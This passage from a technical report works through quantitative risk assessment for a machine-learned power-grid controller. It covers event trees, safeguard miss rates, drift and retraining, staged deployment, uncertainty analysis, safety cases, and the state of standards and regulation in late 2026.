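With the filter, timer and fallback controller installed, 33 of every 100 controller failures still reach the staff. Multiplying by the staff's failure probability of 0.1 suggests that about 3 of the 100 would end with a disconnected line, compared with 10 when the staff were the only safeguard.

That calculation uses the wrong conditional probability. The 14 failures caused by bad measurements or an outdated network model also mislead the staff, whose screens show the same data. Suppose the staff fail in half of those 14 cases and in 3.5% of the other 86. This gives 7 + 3 = 10 failures, which matches the original 0.1. The new safeguards remove most of the 86 but none of the 14:

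| Cause of the controller's failure | Cases reaching the staff before | Cases reaching the staff after | Staff fail before | Staff fail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data that everyone shares | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Anything else | 86 | 19 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 10 | 7.7 |

The staff are as capable as before, but they now fail in 23% of the cases that reach them. The new safeguards reduce disconnected lines by about a quarter instead of two-thirds. Giving the staff separate measurements might achieve more than the filter, timer and fallback controller combined. If this brought their failure rate in the 14 cases down to 3.5% as well, they would fail in only 3.5 of the 100 cases, even without those three devices.

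To estimate these figures, engineers can pass the controller's simulated failures through the safeguards in order. They run the filter on all the failures, the fallback controller on the cases it would receive, and the staff drills on whatever remains. This tests each safeguard on the cases it would meet in service. Few failures may reach the drills, so the estimate for the staff will usually be the least certain.

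## Keeping the estimate valid as the model and the grid change

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the grid controller applies to one version of the model and one configuration of the grid. Retraining changes the situations in which the controller fails, while a new wind farm or power line changes how often those situations arise.

### One version on one grid

Suppose the vendor leaves the model alone, but the grid operator rebuilds part of its network during a stormy year. The share of overloads with one other line out rises from 9% to 20%, and the share in storms from 1% to 3%. With the failure fractions from the earlier tests, the failure probability p rises from 0.00038 to

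(0.77 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.002) + (0.03 × 0.020) = 0.0010

*Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a way to correct safety figures when the inputs in service are distributed differently from those in the original tests. Engineers record how active certain neurons are in service, choose a subset of the original tests that matches this activity, and recalculate the safety figures on that subset.

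Smaller changes can also invalidate the risk estimate. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to running machine-learning projects, warns that ageing sensors and updates to surrounding software can shift a model's inputs. A new state estimator therefore counts as a change, even if the controller stays the same.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too severe, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. That argument is weaker for a learned controller, since even a little retraining can alter its behaviour on every input.

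### Why the failure rate is not constant

Engineers often describe hardware failure rates with a bathtub curve. The rate is high at first, while defective units fail, then stays level for years and finally rises as parts wear out. Engineers treat the rate as constant during the level period, so they use one year's failure record to predict the next year's.

A frozen model does not lose early defects with use or wear out, but its failure rate can rise or fall suddenly when the version or the conditions change. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) represents this with a Markov chain, in which a system moves at random between a normal state and increasingly severe states of drift. Suppose the grid controller fails once in 2,000 overloads in normal conditions and once in 50 after a shift, and shifted conditions prevail 2.5% of the time. The average is about 1 in 1,000, but about half the failures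 occur during the roughly nine days a year when conditions have shifted. Engineers who tested only in normal conditions would report 1 in 2,000.

### What to keep after retraining

Some evidence still applies to a new version of the controller because it concerns the controller's surroundings. This includes records of how often each kind of overload occurs, comparisons of the simulator with past disturbances, and the failure rates of the sensors and the communication link. Engineers can also rerun the simulated tests on the new version, provided the vendor has not trained it on them. They cannot repeat years of real service, so they have to decide how much weight to give the old version's record.

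The simplest method is to give each old demand a fixed weight. Suppose the old version completed 3,000 demands without a failure:

| Weight of old demands | Equivalent clean demands | 95% upper bound on p | Further clean demands needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Half | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 1,495 |
| One tenth | 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,695 |
| None | 0 | None | 2,995 |

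At half weight, the grid operator can claim only 1 in 500 for the new version. Restoring the old claim would take about 15 more years of clean service, or the equivalent in simulation. The half weight is a judgement, and a fixed weight can be badly wrong. For example, a million clean demands would count as 500,000, which would support a very strong claim about the new version even though it might have a new fault.

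Salako and colleagues start instead from the assessor's confidence, here called γ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. They suggest basing it on history. If 2 of the vendor's last 20 updates made the controller worse, γ might be 90%. As before, let θ be the confidence that a version's failure probability is at most ε, and b the target. After m clean demands on the old version and n on the new one, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets the target is G / (G + B), where

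G = (γ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ

B = (1 − γ)(1 − b)ⁿ + (γ − θ)(1 − b)ᵐ⁺ⁿ

This form applies when γ is greater than θ, θ is above one half, and the old version could have been nearly perfect. With θ at 70%, ε at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1 in 1,000, the old version's 3,000 clean demands give 80% confidence in the new version before anyone tests it. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,720 clean demands on the new version, compared with 2,330 if the assessor ignored the old version's record.

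A longer record on the old version eventually lowers this figure, to 69% after 10,000 clean demands and 23% after 30,000. The first term of B represents an old version that was nearly perfect and a new one that just misses the target, and no amount of success by the old version is evidence against that possibility. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise find that old evidence helps most while the new version has little operating experience.

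Regression tests check that an update has not broken something that used to work. The engineers run the new version on every past failure and on a large sample of overloads that the old version handled. Suppose the old version failed on 100 of 100,000 simulated overloads. The new one handles 95 of those but fails on 85 others, so p has fallen only from 0.0010 to 0.0009. If the engineers had tested only the past failures, p would have appeared to fall by 95%. The vendor may also have trained the new version on those failures, so the engineers should include variations of them that were not used in training.

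The decision to retrain should account for the cost of all this testing. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an ageing model makes. For the grid controller, a new assessment may well cost more than the training.

### Staged deployment

Doubt about an estimated failure probability can add more to the average risk than the estimate does. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million that has a 90% chance of being right. If the true figure is otherwise 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Evidence from real operation can reduce this doubt, but the grid operator has to limit the harm while collecting that evidence.

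*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline tests, simulation and replay of recorded data, followed by shadow mode, limited deployment and finally full deployment. In shadow mode the controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing controller or the staff continue to act.

Shadow mode shows whether the measurements arrive, whether the controller answers in time and how often it meets unfamiliar conditions. It cannot show the effect of a command that nobody sent. Suppose the controller agrees with the staff in 80 of a year's 100 overloads. The outcomes of those 80 are fair evidence about its commands. The engineers have to simulate the results for the other 20, which are probably the overloads where a mistake is most likely. Once the staff have acted, the controller's later commands also respond to a situation that the staff created.

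The same difficulty arises whenever someone overrules a controller. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after a car's monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad also show that records which count failures without giving their type can make an assessment too optimistic, even when the method is conservative. The grid operator should therefore log whether each command was missing, wrong, late or unneeded.

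With limited authority, the controller's commands have real effects, so engineers can see how the equipment and the staff respond, but only in the situations the limits allow. If the controller acts only when all other lines are in service, it will handle about 90 overloads a year. It never failed in that situation in the earlier tests, and the entire estimate of 0.00038 came from the situations this stage leaves out. Engineers would therefore learn almost nothing about those situations from a year without failures.

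The controller doesn't face real demands from the whole profile until it has full authority, and then it faces only 100 a year. At that point, its decisions can no longer be compared with what the staff would have done.

### Extending operation from a clean record

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask how much further operation a clean record justifies. Their assessor states only a prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The worst-case result then depends on how long the future period is compared with the record. The table gives the prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap, and applies it to five clean years on the grid, counting any controller failure as a mishap:

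| Future period compared with the record | Prior confidence needed | After five clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as long | 92% | 25 years |
| Equally long | 82% | 5 years |
| One fifth | 50% | 1 year |
| One twenty-fifth | 7% | 10 weeks |

Bishop and colleagues do not expect complex learned systems to be free of faults, so they let the assessor assume a very small failure probability instead of zero, as long as it adds little risk over the period in question. A grid controller that fails once in 10,000 overloads has a 1% chance of failing in the next year and a 5% chance over five years. The assumption is therefore reasonable for about a year, but over five years it would use up the whole 5% allowance.

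For a vendor, the horizon also depends on how fast sales grow. If a record justifies five times as much operation again, one failure-free year with a constant fleet covers the next five years. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, that year covers only the next √6 − 1 years (about 1.45), because more units are running each month. In one example, doubling production after five years shortens the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. These figures treat each unit's operation as separate evidence, which would overstate the evidence from controllers that all meet the same disturbance on one grid.

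The method provides confidence only if there has not been a single mishap and neither the system nor its use has changed. A vendor that retrains the grid controller every year could therefore never count more than about 100 overloads as evidence, unless it could show that its updates do no harm. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may simply make its failure probability go up and down.

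### Learning from near misses

A few years without an outage are weak evidence when the target is one outage in 100 years. Precursor analysis uses events that could have become accidents, such as a command that the filter blocked or an overload that the staff relieved after the controller failed. For each event, the analyst calculates the probability that it would have led to an accident.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how US nuclear regulators do this. After an event such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that failed with it. If equipment was only out of order for a time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage. Either kind generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, although some plants have a higher threshold for the first kind.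 Hunter (2025) reports in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that staff screened 165 event reports from 2024, analysed 24 and found nine precursors, with a tenth coming from an inspection. Two of the 74 precursors in ten years account for about 65% of the total risk.

The grid operator could use the safeguard figures already estimated. A wrong command caused by shared bad data then has a 0.5 chance of ending in an outage. For any other wrong command, the failure rates of the filter, the fallback controller and the staff give (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) × 0.035 = 0.0084. Suppose a disappointing controller fails seven times in ten years without causing an outage:

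| Event | Chance of an outage | Events in ten years | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong command from shared bad data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Other wrong command | 0.0084 | 4 | 0.03 |
| No command | 0.007 | 2 | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.55 outages in ten years, or 0.055 a year, more than five times the tolerable rate. Counting outages alone would not have revealed a problem. But most of the total comes from one event, and one event in ten years is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

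*The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that nuclear analysts can rank near misses this way because they have detailed risk models of each plant. If the grid operator's event tree omits a path to an outage, the precursor analysis will omit it too. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, instead estimates accident probability from how many kinds of precursor occur and how often. Its calibration uses observed accidents, which a grid operator with a new controller would not have.

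### Updating the risk in service

Some researchers want to update the risk estimate while the system runs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a shift detector, SafeML, to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. SafeML measures how far new inputs are from the training data and flags a statistically significant difference. The network combines this flag with other evidence to calculate the probability of each safety state.

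They demonstrated it on a simulated line of vehicles following a leader, with a neural network reading speed-limit signs. Without SafeML, "fully safe" could still be the most likely of six states, at 42%, when the network misread a sign. In all eight cases SafeML flagged, the most likely state was a critical failure of the sign reader, at 42% to 54%, and the system would fall back to a more cautious mode. Two of the eight were false alarms on signs the network had read correctly.

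The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it does not show that the probabilities are right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on signs that the classifier had misread, so their cases do not give a false-alarm rate for normal driving. They also did not compare the network's probabilities with observed accident frequencies. To use the method on the grid, an assessor would have to measure how often the controller fails with and without a flag. If it failed on 1 in 100 flagged overloads, the expected outage rate during flagged periods would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, ten times the tolerable rate.

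Markov models can include the time spent on retraining. In *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko model a system with four states: fully working, partly working, failed and retraining. They calculate that it is fully or partly working 89.3% of the time. A more detailed version, in which retraining changes the failure rates, gives 90.0%. They conclude that retraining is the main limit on availability.

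The input rates were not measured on a real system, and their units are inconsistent. The table labels every rate as per year, but the descriptions imply that some are per day and others per hour. Planned retraining takes up about 5% of the time in the simpler model, but the two hours a month given in the description would be about 0.3%. The conclusion about retraining may therefore come from the mixed units.

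The structure is still useful for the grid. Take the controller that fails once in 2,000 overloads normally and once in 50 after a shift. Suppose a shift comes after two years on average, detecting it takes a month, and a fallback controller that fails once in 100 then takes over for a month of retraining and testing. The average failure probability is

(24 × 0.0005 + 1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01) / 26 = 0.0016

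Detecting the shift within a week lowers this to 0.0011, and halving the month of retraining as well lowers it to 0.0009, which meets the target. The grid operator would have to monitor the inputs to detect the shift that quickly. Counting failures would be too slow, because at a rate of one failure in 50 overloads, the average wait for a failure is six months.

### When to withdraw the controller or repeat the assessment

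The grid operator should choose its triggers before deployment, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the controller running:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The wrong version is running, or essential measurements are missing | Switch to the fallback controller at once |
| Shared bad data cause a wrong command | Switch to a fallback that does not use those data, and warn the staff |
| The controller fails once | Find the cause, update the estimate and add the case to the regression tests |
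| The controller fails twice within a year, counting commands the filter blocked | Withdraw it and repeat the assessment |
| The vendor retrains the model, or someone changes the filter or state estimator | Test the new combination before release |
| The network changes, or the new mix of overloads pushes p above 0.001 | Recalculate, and restrict the controller's authority meanwhile |
| The shift detector raises an alarm | Check which situations have become more common, and test those |

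A controller that exactly meets its target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first year, so one failure does not show that the estimate was wrong. The chance of two is only about 0.5% if failures are independent.

False alarms need a limit as well. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) presents a detector for gradual shifts that has a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A grid operator that checked monthly and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm each time would expect one about every eight years.

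Triggers also become less effective if people redefine what counts as a failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a safeguard that disengages a learned perception system and recommends keeping the original measure even after operators relax how they use the safeguard. In its example, the updated risk can exceed the target before any harm has occurred. If control-room staff get used to late commands, the grid operator should keep counting them as failures.

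Withdrawing a controller can increase risk if the fallback is less reliable. A controller that has drifted to one failure in 200 overloads misses its target by a factor of five, but it is still twice as reliable as a fallback that fails once in 100. In that case, the grid operator would do better to keep the controller running until a replacement is ready, with extra staff on duty and less load on vulnerable lines.

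## Combining the estimates and deciding whether to deploy

The assessor now has a figure for every branch of the event tree: how often overloads occur, how often the controller fails, and how often each safeguard misses a failure. Multiplying these figures gives an outage rate to compare with the grid operator's target of one uncontrolled outage in 100 years. Whether the controller meets that target depends mostly on which miss rates the assessor uses.

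### The complete event tree

To keep the tree small, we count the filter and its fallback controller as one safeguard and leave out the timer. As before, we assume every disconnected line causes an uncontrolled outage. Suppose the filter and the staff each missed 1 failure in 10 in tests covering all kinds of overload. But the controller fails only in hard cases such as storms, where each safeguard misses half of the failures that reach it.

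```
Overload     Controller   Filter      Staff       Outcome         Frequency a year
             relieves     relieves    relieve                     Average   Hard-case
             line?        line?       line?                       misses    misses

100 a year -+- yes ------------------------------ relieved        99.9      99.9
            |
            +- no -------+- yes ----------------- relieved late   0.09      0.05
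                         |
                         +- no ------+- yes ----- relieved late   0.009     0.025
                                     |
                                     +- no ------ outage          0.001     0.025
```

With the average miss rates, the bottom path gives 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 outages a year, or one every 1,000 years, which is ten times better than the target. With the hard-case rates, it gives 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one every 40 years, which misses the target. The controller is equally reliable in both calculations. Even the second estimate is fairly generous, because it assumes that the filter and the staff miss independently within the hard cases.

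The earlier breakdown by cause, which included the timer and traced 14 of every 100 controller failures to shared bad data, gives a result between the two. In that breakdown, 7.7 of every 100 controller failures ended in a disconnected line, or one outage in 130 years. An assessor who has not measured the miss rates on real controller failures cannot tell which of the three results applies, so we continue with the worst one.

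With the hard-case rates, the system would meet the target if the controller failed at most once in 2,500 demands, or if the filter and the staff each missed at most about 32% of the hard cases.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

None of the four inputs is known exactly. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in each of these ranges:

| Input | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads a year | 100 | 80 to 125 |
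| Controller fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 1,000 |
| Filter misses a hard case | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.8 |
| Staff miss a hard case | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.8 |

Multiplying the four highest values would exaggerate the risk, since all four are unlikely to be that high at once. Analysts use sampling instead:

1. Give each input a probability distribution that fits its range.
2. Draw one value from each distribution and multiply them along the path.
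3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and read off the average and the middle 90%.

If all the inputs follow lognormal distributions, the middle 90% of the sampled outage rates runs from one outage in 150 years to one in 11. The median is one in 40 years, but the average is higher, at 0.034 a year or one outage in 29 years, because a few samples have very high rates. Only about 12% of the samples meet the target.

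The average is the natural figure to compare with the target, but a cautious regulator might want more assurance. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that, under one of the standard's routes, engineers calculate a hardware failure probability from uncertain failure rates, often by sampling, and choose a value they can support with, for example, 90% confidence. The equivalent value for the grid controller is 0.069 outages a year, or one in 14 years.

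Analysts have to sample inputs jointly when they rest on the same evidence. If engineers measured the filter's and the staff's misses on the same 20 simulated storms, and those storms were unusually easy, both estimates are too low. Drawing one shared value for the two raises the average to 0.037 outages a year and widens the range to between one outage in 170 years and one in 9.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the die is fair is epistemic. The range from sampling describes epistemic uncertainty about the outage rate. Even if the assessor knew the rate was exactly 0.025, the number of outages in the next 20 years would still depend on chance, with a 39% probability of at least one.

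Sampling does not account for uncertainty about the structure of the tree. If the assessor repeats the calculation with the average miss rates and the same relative spreads, the range runs from one outage in 3,700 years to one in 270. This range does not overlap the earlier one, yet either would look like a careful result on its own, so the assessor should show both or give each a probability. If the assessor gives the average miss rates a 70% probability of being right, the average is still 0.011 outages a year, slightly above the target.

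The confidence values that some models report with each output should not be used in the tree. For example, 99.9% confidence should not be entered as a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Adelard advises against using these values as probabilities or in any reliability calculation, because they are at best approximations of the model's internal state.

### Ranking the contributors

Importance measures show which events in the tree matter most. Three are in common use:

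- Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the event.
- Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event always happened.
- Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the risk would fall if it never happened.

A tree with one path to an outage has little to rank, so suppose there is another. On 1 overload in 50,000 the communication link is down, and no command gets through from the controller, the fallback or the staff. This adds 0.002 outages a year, for a total of 0.027:

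| Event | Share of the risk | Rise if it always happened | Fall if it never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 93% | 930 times | 13.5 times |
| Filter misses | 93% | 1.9 times | 13.5 times |
| Staff miss | 93% | 1.9 times | 13.5 times |
| Link is down | 7% | 3,700 times | 1.1 times |

The link contributes little to the risk because it is so reliable, but the grid operator has to keep it reliable, since nothing else would prevent an outage if it failed. The filter contributes a large share of the risk, but it already misses so often that losing it completely would only about double the outage rate.

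These measures change one event at a time, so they don't show the effect of a cause shared by several events. Halving the controller's failures, the filter's misses or the staff's misses would each roughly halve the outage rate. If the grid operator could instead bring both miss rates in hard cases down to the average of 1 in 10, the frequency of the main path would fall by a factor of 25. An assessor should therefore also calculate the importance of each shared cause by changing every branch it affects.

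The controller's failure probability accounts for most of the width of the range. On a logarithmic scale, it contributes about 71% of the variance, compared with 13% for each safeguard and 3% for the number of overloads. More testing of the controller would therefore narrow the range the most, although the narrower range might still center on a rate that misses the target.

### Stating the assumptions with the result

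A reader who sees only "one outage in 40 years" cannot tell what would change it. The assessor can list the main assumptions and recalculate with each one altered, starting from 0.025 outages a year and leaving the link aside:

| Assumption | Alternative | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and staff miss independently within hard cases | They miss the same half | 0.05 |
| The simulator covers every important situation | Missing ice storms add 0.0005 to the controller's failure probability | 0.038 |
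| Staff keep their skills | After years without practice, they miss 90% of hard cases | 0.045 |
| The mix of overloads stays the same | Storms double the controller's failure probability | 0.05 |

All four alternatives make the result worse. If the last three applied together, there would be 0.135 outages a year, or about one every seven years.

An outage rate also doesn't show how large the outages are, so Paté-Cornell recommends giving decision-makers the probability of exceeding each level of loss. She also wants the analyst to keep risk preferences out of the estimate so that decision-makers can apply their own.

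### Comparing the controller with the present arrangement

Keeping the controller out of service would not reduce the risk to zero. At present the staff relieve all 100 overloads by hand. They start as soon as the alarm sounds and get plenty of practice, so they do much better than people who have to step in after an automatic system has failed. Suppose they fail once in 2,000 overloads:

| Arrangement | Outages a year | One outage in |
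|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, as now | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Conventional program that fails 1 time in 100, with staff missing 1 failure in 10 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Learned controller, filter and staff | 0.025 | 40 years |
| The same, with separate measurements that cut the staff's misses to 20% | 0.01 | 100 years |

The learned controller misses the target but halves the present rate, so rejecting it would leave customers at higher risk. Accepting it as it is, however, would mean giving up a target that looks achievable. The last row suggests installing the separate measurements first. If that takes a year, the delay adds about 0.025 expected outages, a modest increase in exchange for lowering the rate to 0.01. If it took ten years, deploying the controller in the meantime would be easier to justify.

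The comparison is less certain than it looks in the table. If the 0.05 comes from one outage in 20 years of records, the 95% interval for the present rate runs from about one outage every 790 years to more than one every four years. The grid operator would learn more by giving its staff and the controller the same simulated overloads, including the hard ones, and counting the failures of each.

British nuclear law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard applies this test to AI and concludes that the benefits must outweigh the new risks in each application. If a conventional system can already do the job reliably, an operator will struggle to justify a learned one. Adelard also considers a learned system unlikely to beat the existing solution on every input, and doubts that doing slightly better on some inputs would justify using it. The case for the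 grid controller is stronger because the conventional program in the table does worse. But if the controller fails in storms that the staff now handle well, the grid operator should consider keeping the staff in control during those storms.

### The dispute over using the numbers

People who favour quantification argue that qualitative analysis is worse. According to Paté-Cornell, it often mixes facts with experts' feelings, gives no rational way to compare risks when money is limited, and generally ignores dependencies. She illustrates the last problem with three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. In the grid example, a panel that rated the controller, the filter and the staff "reliable" would probably have approved all three. Only the calculation with hard-case miss rates shows why the combination is inadequate.

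Critics can point to scenarios that nobody lists, such as the tsunami missing from the Fukushima operator's estimate. Defenders reply that a qualitative review would have missed the same scenario, and Paté-Cornell argues that ignoring a rare but grave event should at least be an explicit decision. That reply is fair, but omissions still bias the estimate, because leaving out a path to an outage can only lower the total. A result that exceeds the risk target is therefore stronger evidence than one that meets it, unless the assessor has been pessimistic elsewhere.

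Another complaint is false precision. A figure such as 0.025 looks like a measurement, but a different assumption about the miss rates can change it by a factor of 25. Giving a range helps only if it covers the disagreement about miss rates as well as sampling error.

The hardest objection to answer is that assessors often set beta and the other figures for joint failure by judgement. Defenders can say that judgement is unavoidable. A grid operator that buys a second controller for safety has already assumed that the two will not always fail together, and writing down a beta factor lets others challenge that assumption. But Paté-Cornell would limit experts to questions on which they have real experience, and almost nobody has long experience of joint failures between learned controllers. By her standard, an expert's beta of 0.1 for two such controllers deserves little weight. The assessor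 should measure how much the controllers' failures overlap or give no credit for the second one.

Engineers had similar doubts about conventional hardware. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508 sets a minimum number of dangerous hardware faults that a subsystem must tolerate, whatever its calculated failure probability. She says the rule limits trust in the calculation, because optimistic failure rates can make a design look better than it is. For a complex device in which 60 to 90% of faults are either safe or detected, a single unit can support only SIL 1, and a redundant pair can support SIL 2. The idea is sound, but the rule counts only hardware faults, so two computers running copies of one model could satisfy it and still make the same wrong decision.

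On balance, the calculation is worth keeping despite the objections. It works well for comparing designs and finding the assumptions that matter, but it is much weaker as proof that a system meets a target, especially when most of the claimed safety comes from multiplying probabilities that nobody has measured together.

### Safety cases and risk bounds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It includes reasons for believing the calculation, which the calculation cannot supply. For the grid controller, the main claim would be that it causes no more than one uncontrolled outage in 100 years. That claim depends on several others:

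- The controller fails on at most 1 in 1,000 overloads, as shown by tests that match the operational profile.
- When the controller fails, the safeguards together miss at most 1 failure in 10, as shown by running them on the controller's own failures.
- The simulator reproduces recorded disturbances well enough to support both results.
- The operator will withdraw or retest the controller when the model or the grid changes.

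A reviewer can reject one claim without redoing the whole analysis. Here the claim about the safeguards does not hold, because they miss a quarter of the controller's failures.

Safety cases suit learned controllers because much of the evidence, such as the history of the training data, has no natural place in an event tree. Adelard has already prepared example cases for AI in a trial with Britain's nuclear regulator. But a safety case can be persuasive and wrong, particularly if the people who wrote it also want to deploy the system. Even a 2019 draft of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that calls for a safety case, warned that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The grid operator should pay an independent reviewer to look for evidence against each claim.

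If an estimate is disputed, assessors can replace it with a risk bound, a limit that holds under weaker assumptions. The filter and the staff cannot both miss a failure more often than either one does, so at most half of the controller's failures get past both. The outage rate is then at most 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, however closely their misses are related. If assessors assume that no safeguard catches any failures, the limit is 0.1 a year.

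Neither bound meets the target, but a controller that fails at most once in 5,000 overloads would meet it, however the filter's and the staff's misses are related. Demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent overloads without a failure, which is feasible in simulation if the simulator is good enough. The grid operator can also limit the consequences of a failure, for example by not letting the controller act on lines whose loss could start a cascade.

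A bound is less useful for ranking improvements, because it depends on the worst case and may not change when the system gets better. It is therefore best used alongside an ordinary estimate. If even the bound meets the target, the dispute over dependence no longer matters.

### What international standards require

As of early December 2026, none of the standards or regulators considered here sets a maximum acceptable probability of a learned controller making a wrong decision.

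IEC 61508 requires a failure probability or rate only for random hardware faults. Experts differ on how strictly the 2010 edition excludes AI. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI, while Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reads it as rating AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neutral at SIL 1. The two readings are closer than they sound, because a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique has to justify it, and the standard's requirements for a clear specification and predictable behaviour make that difficult.

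Service experience is unlikely to solve the problem. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests that a device needs 30 million hours of operation, across at least ten applications, before manufacturers can call it proven in use. One grid controller would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and Lundteigen notes that upgrades can invalidate the data.

The third edition will include AI, but it is not yet in force. Voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to an IEC listing. IEC's draft scope for the general part divides AI into three classes. Roughly, developers can assess class I with existing safety methods and class II with additional ones, while nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. The draft covers class I directly and class II in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Safety integrity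 levels can apply to the hardware that runs any of the classes. For the software itself, IEC's draft grades development techniques by the capability needed and does not require a failure probability.

The classes come from TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. Its late draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), qualitatively compares the risks of different classes and uses of AI. It offers information and methods, so a developer cannot comply with it the way it could with a standard.

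TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions. The grid operator's controller and filter would fall under the first two. There is no failure probability in the entry. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

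Road-vehicle guidance comes closer to requiring a numerical target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component. Engineers have not done this for cars that drive themselves but hand back control on request. The grid example has such a target, 1 in 1,000, but only because the designer assumed the safeguards miss 1 failure in 10.

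### What nuclear regulators accept

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no separate numerical limit for AI. On a page last updated in November 2026, it calls its existing framework "generally sufficient" but says some areas need clearer guidance. That judgement comes from a 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found possible gaps in 71 of the guides.

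Some of the regulatory gaps concern evidence that a PRA would need. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists recommendations for guidance on testing that covers rare events and on fail-safe design. The working group preferred new guidance documents to new rules or reliance on consensus AI standards. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulations mostly leave the choice of calculation method open but require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal.

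In September 2024, Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. The NRC describes it as a set of guiding principles and mentions no numerical target. Adelard, a contractor, recommends analysing the whole system around the AI in a report for the British regulator, and expects that AI will not be an option for some highly critical functions. The report is advice, not official policy. Britain has set a numerical target for software before, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for Sizewell B's protection system, but that program was far easier to analyse than a neural network.

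### Rules for electricity grids

NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to a North American grid whether a person or a learned controller operates the equipment. The rules for remedial action schemes, the closest conventional equivalent of the grid controller, require planners to check what happens when a component malfunctions, but not to estimate how often it will. A controller could therefore pass the check even though it malfunctions too often, or fail the check because of a malfunction that might happen once in a million years.

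Mondaq (2026) reports that by August no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. In September, New York ordered twice-yearly reports on AI use, but the order does not approve a failure rate. Mondaq also warns that frequent model updates may be hard to reconcile with NERC's cybersecurity rules on configuration changes.

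The EU AI Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its main duties for these systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products such as lifts. They generally apply to a controller already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A grid operator that plans to retrain its controller every year should find out early whether retraining counts as such a change.

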